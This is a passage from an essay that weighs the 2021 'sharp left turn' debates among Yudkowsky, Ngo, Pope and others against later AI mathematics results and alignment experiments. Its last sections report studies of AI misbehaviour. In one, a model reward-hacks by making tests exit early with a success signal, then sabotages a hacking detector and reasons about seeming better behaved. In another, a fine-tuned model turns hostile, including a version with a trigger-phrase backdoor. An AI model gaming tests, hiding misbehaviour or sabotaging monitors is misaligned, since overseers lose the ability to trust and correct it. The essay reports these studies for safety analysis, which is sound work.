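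He sees no comparable waste in AI, where the weights keep what each training step has put into them. Companies usually train a new model from scratch, which seems to throw away a lifetime of learning, but little is lost because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used about 11% of what the new one uses (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). Recovering all of it would give a small gain, far short of a billionfold one.

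Pope says AI would jump in capability for the same reason humans did only if developers built a learner inside the training process, gave it about a billion times more resources than the process that shapes it, and left it unsupervised. He compares this to fitting cars with landmines for hubcaps. If a reckless company did that and its cars blew up, he argues, other carmakers would have nothing to learn from the explosions. Researchers have tried training one learner inside another, but later work on one well-known method got about the same results after removing almost all of the inner learning.

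The weak point is the claim to know why human capabilities grew so quickly. Critics point out that many animals pass on some of what they learn, through teaching and imitation, and that monkeys' brains devote a good deal of capacity to copying actions they see. If a better way to pass on learning was so valuable and so easy to build, it is odd that it went unused for so long. Perhaps something else changed first, such as the use of fire or symbolic language, and made knowledge more valuable to pass on. One defender of Pope replied that imitation teaches how to do something but not why it works, and is far weaker than speech. In his own essay, Ngo had considered several explanations for animals' lack of culture and gave none a probability above 45%.

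Mowshowitz thought Pope was wrong about how evidence works. He argued in his response that if civilization had taken millions of years to develop, with people consciously maximizing their genetic fitness, everyone would have become more relaxed about AI, so what did happen must count as evidence too. Pope answered in his long comment that this imagined history was close to impossible. He added that humanity's jump in capability was just as likely whether or not growing minds generally tend to make such jumps, so the jump is not evidence for that tendency.

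Mowshowitz is right that human history provides some evidence about an abrupt jump in AI, but that evidence can be negligible, as Pope says. Someone might give such a jump a 50% chance, and would have lowered this to 10% after seeing a gradual human history. If they thought beforehand that there was only a 1% chance of a gradual history, then seeing the real one should raise their estimate from 50% to 50.4%.

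But Pope needs to be very sure of his explanation. Suppose that, without any general tendency, culture had only an 80% chance of producing the human jump. The arithmetic Christiano used for chimpanzees would then raise a belief in the tendency from 50% to as much as 56%, which would give Soares a little support.

### Systems that go on learning

Pope still thought that AI could advance very quickly, either by AI systems taking over more and more of AI research or by their gathering new data to teach themselves new skills. Mowshowitz found both very similar to what humans did when they worked out how to teach one another. He expected that if thousands of copies of an AI researcher worked at machine speed, the gap between human-level AI and vast superintelligence would be a few years at most, which seemed sharp enough to him.

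Pope replied that a sharp left turn involves both a fast rise in abilities and the failure of whatever had kept the system's behavior good. He listed eight methods of alignment and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and didn't expect any of the advances to ruin any of the methods. He suggested that researchers test this by picking from the 88 pairs at random. The test is good for advances like those on the list. Mowshowitz objected that it can only cover systems at present levels of ability, and that the people Pope is criticizing expect the methods to fail at higher levels.

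Steven Byrnes raised a different problem in the comments on Pope's essay in 2023. He wrote that language models couldn't learn autonomously, while humans could, as could AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. He expected later AI systems to gain the ability. In his 2025 review, "'Sharp Left Turn' discourse", he connected autonomous learning with the human ability to tell whether ideas are coherent and make sense. For example, people worked out physics without a textbook, over many generations, by having ideas and discarding the ones that didn't make sense or failed in experiments.

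Pope argued that this kind of learning depends on being better at recognizing good work than at producing it. A model produces many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the next model trains on those. If a model gets 100 out of 1,000 problems right, a perfect checker passes on only those 100 answers. A checker that also accepts one wrong answer in ten adds 90 wrong answers, so almost half of the new training data is wrong. Chess has a perfect checker, since the rules determine who won, and mathematical proofs come close to having one. Pope doubted that most important subjects have checkers this reliable, and expected an AI entering a new field to need new data from the world, just as human scientists do.

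This may well limit how fast a system's abilities can grow by such means, but it is less reassuring about the system's goals. If checkers are unreliable even for engineering designs, which eventually work or don't, they are unlikely to be more reliable for motives. Pope considered self-chosen data the riskier of his two routes, because its feedback loops could shift a system's values away from ones people can live with. He thought the risk was manageable, although he found the long-term effects of training models on other models' output harder to predict.

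Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor comparison and that learning within a lifetime is a better one. He restates the worry in those terms with a story about a demigod, Ev, who designs humans and then leaves. Ev writes the genome, as a programmer writes training code. Each later invention that triggers the rewards she chose creates new preferences, by the same steps Pope describes for ice cream. Because Ev has left, she can't follow Pope's advice about bad actions.

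An AI that stops learning at release isn't in this position, but one that keeps learning for years would be much closer to it unless its developers kept revising the original reward function.

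## What AI systems trained since 2021 show

The speakers in the 2021 conversations were arguing about systems that nobody had built. Some made forecasts, and there are now five years of results to compare them with. Researchers have also started to train a system on one thing, repeat the training with a single detail changed, and see how each version behaves outside its training, which nobody can do with human evolution.

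### An AI that only proves theorems

Early in the 5 September session, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everybody. He imagined training a system in which one part sets theorems and another tries to prove them. He expected that such an AI would, by default, become far better than any human at proving theorems "without having goals about real-world outcomes".

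Yudkowsky didn't rule out that a shallow mind could prove hard theorems. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. A plausible way to save the world would then be to build a shallow mind that memorized huge numbers of proof patterns by practicing on its own and used memory and search to make up for its lack of understanding. He wasn't sure this would work. Human mathematicians pursue goals all the time, since they prove small theorems on the way to large ones, so he thought a prover built like GPT-3 would need something like AlphaZero around it to direct the search. His main objection was that he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world.

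In a later session, Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though he expected it to need new techniques. Yudkowsky also felt that math was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. He said that computers had mastered Go but not math.

Three years later, DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a system much like the one they had described. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

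The results of 2026 went beyond school contests to open research problems. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, an internal version of the company's Astra model solved ten problems, each open for at least a decade, for roughly $2,000 in computing. In September, a stronger internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about the unpublished research of outside mathematicians. If the model drew on that research, the proof would be just as correct but would be weaker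 evidence of the model's own reasoning.

In six papers released on 4 December, OpenAI reported that an internal model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing four-dimensional spaces that can be matched to the ordinary sphere with stretching and creasing, but not smoothly. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, explains that one paper distinguishes these spaces from the sphere with a tool from knot theory, while the Lean proof of the main result takes a different route. Finding two routes to the same theorem suggests that the model didn't just get lucky in its search.

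The best-documented case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. In August 2026, Anthropic had dozens of copies of its model Claude write out a proof in Lean. They finished in 11 days, after proving about 30,000 smaller theorems and writing 13 million lines of code. The one researcher in charge gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project with the same aim, notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude followed a 1995 account of the proof rather than the modern version he had chosen. The work therefore shows how long a system can keep reasoning accurately, but it is little evidence of original thought. The new theorems are much better evidence of that.

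Ngo was right that AI could overtake human mathematicians before any AI took over the world. The rest of his forecast is still open, because nobody trained the strongest systems the way he described. Claude and Astra learned from all kinds of human writing, and companies also use such models as agents that carry out tasks in the world. We can't tell from them whether mathematical training alone would have led to wider goals. AlphaProof comes closer to his conditions, but a system that can only write proofs has few ways to show any other goal.

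The outcome is also only weak evidence for or against Yudkowsky's view. He had said that his model allowed for a superhuman prover without such goals, but had added that reality might turn out otherwise.

### More than more layers

Yudkowsky had stronger doubts about systems that learn by predicting text. He suspected that more layers alone would not turn GPT-3 into a true general intelligence. In the later session, he said GPT-3's success had not convinced him that its design would reach human-equivalent performance with 300 trillion weights, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

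He was pretty sure that GPT-4 wouldn't start to write reasonable science papers that were correct. For a GPT-5 with the same design but more layers and training, his answer was still largely "nope". He would also have been surprised if people found a way to get science out of shallow systems within five years, by 2026, though he couldn't absolutely rule out a scientist that had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour.

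He was right about GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and did not do original science. But by 2026, models that had started out as text predictors were producing new and correct mathematics, sooner than his remarks suggest he expected.

However, he was talking about GPT-3's design with more layers, and developers have done much more than add layers. They now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, let them reason at length before replying, and give them tools. His literal statement may therefore still be true. His broader expectation that a different kind of system would overtake the GPT line looks less accurate, because the core of these models is still a large network that first learned to predict text.

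One of Yudkowsky's reasons has held up better. He thought that people would probably be able to make a dangerous AI more capable by running it for longer or on more chips, which they couldn't do with GPT-3. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo objected that it was hard to give a neural network more computing power while it ran, and Yudkowsky replied that people were likely to invent better versions for that reason. He also pointed out that people could keep running more of an AI, whereas they can't enlarge human brains or join them together.

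In the Fermat project, for example, Claude's agents wrote about six billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person reading day and night would need 34 years to read them all. This difference between AI and human evolution is a reason to expect faster progress in AI, whereas most of the differences that Yudkowsky's critics raised were reasons for reassurance.

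#### Deep or shallow?

It is harder to say if these models think deeply in Yudkowsky's sense. When Ngo asked which mental steps were needed to invent nanotechnology, Yudkowsky mentioned discarding the generalizations behind one's earlier questions and inventing new ways to represent a problem. The work on Erdős's problem somewhat resembles this. The model used symmetries of certain number systems, studied in algebraic number theory, to build dense patterns of points. The Decoder reports that the mathematicians involved had thought it far-fetched to apply these tools to a basic problem in plane geometry. According to Will Sawin of Princeton, the new patterns gain about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, while Erdős had expected practically no gain.

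The tools had been standard in number theory for decades, and a very well-read system that tried thousands of unlikely combinations might have come across this one without much insight. But it can't simply have been repeating an argument it had read. When Ngo asked about a future GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor, Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new or come from the internet. He thought a system could make points taken from the internet without being able to do science, but a new theorem counts as a new point.

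Yudkowsky had also noticed a selection effect. If some tasks need less depth than people assume, AI will do those tasks surprisingly early. This may well be true of mathematics. But anyone can use this argument to call a task shallow once a machine has done it, so it is only informative if people say beforehand which tasks are deep. Yudkowsky did say that he would be surprised if keeping up with the far reaches of human mathematics proved harder than developing nanotechnology, and so far AI has done the first but not the second.

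He also gave Ngo three reasons why science is more dangerous than theorem-proving. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, while a computer can check a proof. Science requires hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model that world. Many sciences also require experiments, which the AI has to plan by reasoning about the effects of its actions. The first reason also helps explain why mathematics came early, because a developer can reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, without needing people to judge the proofs. So progress in mathematics is only moderate evidence of how soon AI will do equally original work in a field like biology.

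Ngo and Yudkowsky had disagreed about where shallow AI, meaning AI without much general intelligence, would stall. Ngo argued that it would do better at research than the least able tenth of people, and that it would be a strange coincidence if it then stalled in the narrow gap between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that it would stall below that tenth. Language models have since gone from talking fluently about science to proving new theorems in a few years. If they are still shallow, Ngo's argument was a good one. If they became deep along the way, they are no longer the kind of system the two were discussing, and Yudkowsky could say that depth arrived as he predicted, though in a design he doubted. Neither of them had defined depth precisely enough to settle whether today's models have it.

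### Have narrow skills become broad ones?

In Yudkowsky's story about handaxes, selection for a few skills gave humans the ability to build nuclear reactors. The mathematical results of 2026 aren't a second example of this, because Claude, the general-purpose model Anthropic used for the Fermat proof, had already trained on an enormous range of subjects. Claude's broad ability comes mainly from the breadth of that training data, and selection gave our ancestors nothing similar.

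A closer parallel would be a network that learned only to prove theorems but could then write persuasive advertisements. Researchers could take a model trained on no text about people, train it more and more on proofs, and measure its other abilities as it improved. A rise in those abilities would support the argument from handaxes, while no change despite better proofs would support Ngo's view. Testing a chatbot can't distinguish between the two views, because its training covered the other subjects directly.

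The Fermat project offers one piece of evidence that an AI can gain some skills without gaining related ones. In the first attempts, the agents proved theorems but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that maps how the theorems depend on each other and describes each one in plain language. The agents could then look up what to do next. Ngo had imagined an AI that loses track of long tasks and had expected people to fill in such gaps, and both happened here. However, the gap closed within the same project, so a missing skill of this kind may not keep a system weak for long.

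### Behavior that leaves the training behind

Yudkowsky's claim about goals is harder to test than his claim about abilities, and it isn't obvious how much we can learn about it from today's systems. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah wondered whether their real disagreement was over how much people can learn about a superintelligence by testing systems they can control. Yudkowsky's confidence would make more sense to him if the answer were almost nothing. That might be so if weaker systems lack the core of general intelligence, if they behave well only in order to survive, or if progress is too fast for anyone to study the last safe systems.

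Yudkowsky answered that people do learn something from early failures. He gave the example of the 1950s Dartmouth project, whose members hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer. They learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it. By that standard, experiments on present models are more useful for learning what can go wrong than for predicting what will go right.

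#### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described one of the simplest such experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the character still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often running past the coin.

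The network made the same mistake as the forager who always picked the sweetest food. In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same score, so nothing favored one over the other. The experiment confirms that a system can stay skilled in new conditions but stop doing what its training criterion rewarded, though it doesn't show that this usually happens. The network had learned about coins only from the game, and a system that already has the right concept might learn the intended goal more easily. There was also a simple remedy. When the coin was placed at random in a small share of the training levels, the network missed it much less often. Engineers can do this whenever they think of the relevant difference in advance, but that is harder for a superintelligence than for a network playing a coin game.

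#### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure of nearly the opposite kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers praised dictators, gave harmful advice or said that AI should enslave people.

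| Extra training | Harmful or hostile answers to eight selected questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Secure code | about 0% |
| Code with hidden security holes | about 20% |
| Code with the same kind of holes, which the user requests for a security class | about 0% |

The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions that the team had chosen in advance. An openly available model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, showed a weaker effect.

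On a simple reading of the argument from evolution, abilities carry over to new situations but trained goals don't. Here, though, a tendency the model learned on one narrow task appeared in unrelated conversations. Training on insecure code wasn't enough to cause this, because the tendency didn't appear when the users in the training data had a good reason to ask for the same kind of code. The model seems to have learned something closer to "be an assistant that harms people", a character it could already imitate after pretraining. This supports the idea that training can act on concepts a system already has, but it isn't reassuring, because training may pick out a bad concept.

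A less alarming explanation is that the model was playing a fictional villain, and not very consistently, since about four in five of its answers were not hostile. Saying in a chat that AI should rule the world is also very different from steadily pursuing that goal.

The team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. It gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present, so anyone who tested it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong. Good behavior in ordinary tests is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even for a model that isn't clever enough to hide anything on purpose.

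#### Cheating on programming tests

Betley's team had deliberately chosen harmful examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether realistic training could have a similar effect. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing the task. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by trial and error on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to make the test program quit early with the signal for success, so the model was rewarded even if its code was useless.

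When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways training had never rewarded. When researchers had it help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was.

The researchers then added ordinary safety training with prompts that resembled chats. The model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent on longer tasks. This result is the closest of these to Yudkowsky's forecast that an AI's abilities would carry over to new tasks but its corrigibility would not. The narrowness of the safety training could also explain it, and more varied safety training did reduce the problem. That explanation helps developers only as long as they can foresee the kinds of situation a system will meet. In 2021,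 Shah had suggested using AI assistants to search for inputs that make a system behave badly, so that developers could train on those cases. Yudkowsky didn't expect such help to be enough to prevent a disaster.

Preventing the model from cheating also worked, which supports Pope's advice not to reward an AI for bad actions. The most surprising remedy was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. A reduction of that size would bring a 12% rate down to between 1.2% and 3%.

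Natural selection has no counterpart to this remedy, since nobody could have told our ancestors that sweetness only mattered as a sign of nutrition. The model did the same things for the same rewards, but what it learned depended on a line of text that explained what the rewards meant. If an explanation can change what a model learns from a reward, gradient descent on a language model differs from natural selection in a way that affects goals, and the comparison with human evolution becomes weaker. But the remedy relies on developers knowing that their tasks reward cheating. The study's rates also don't show how often such problems arise in normal training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks on which those tricks worked.
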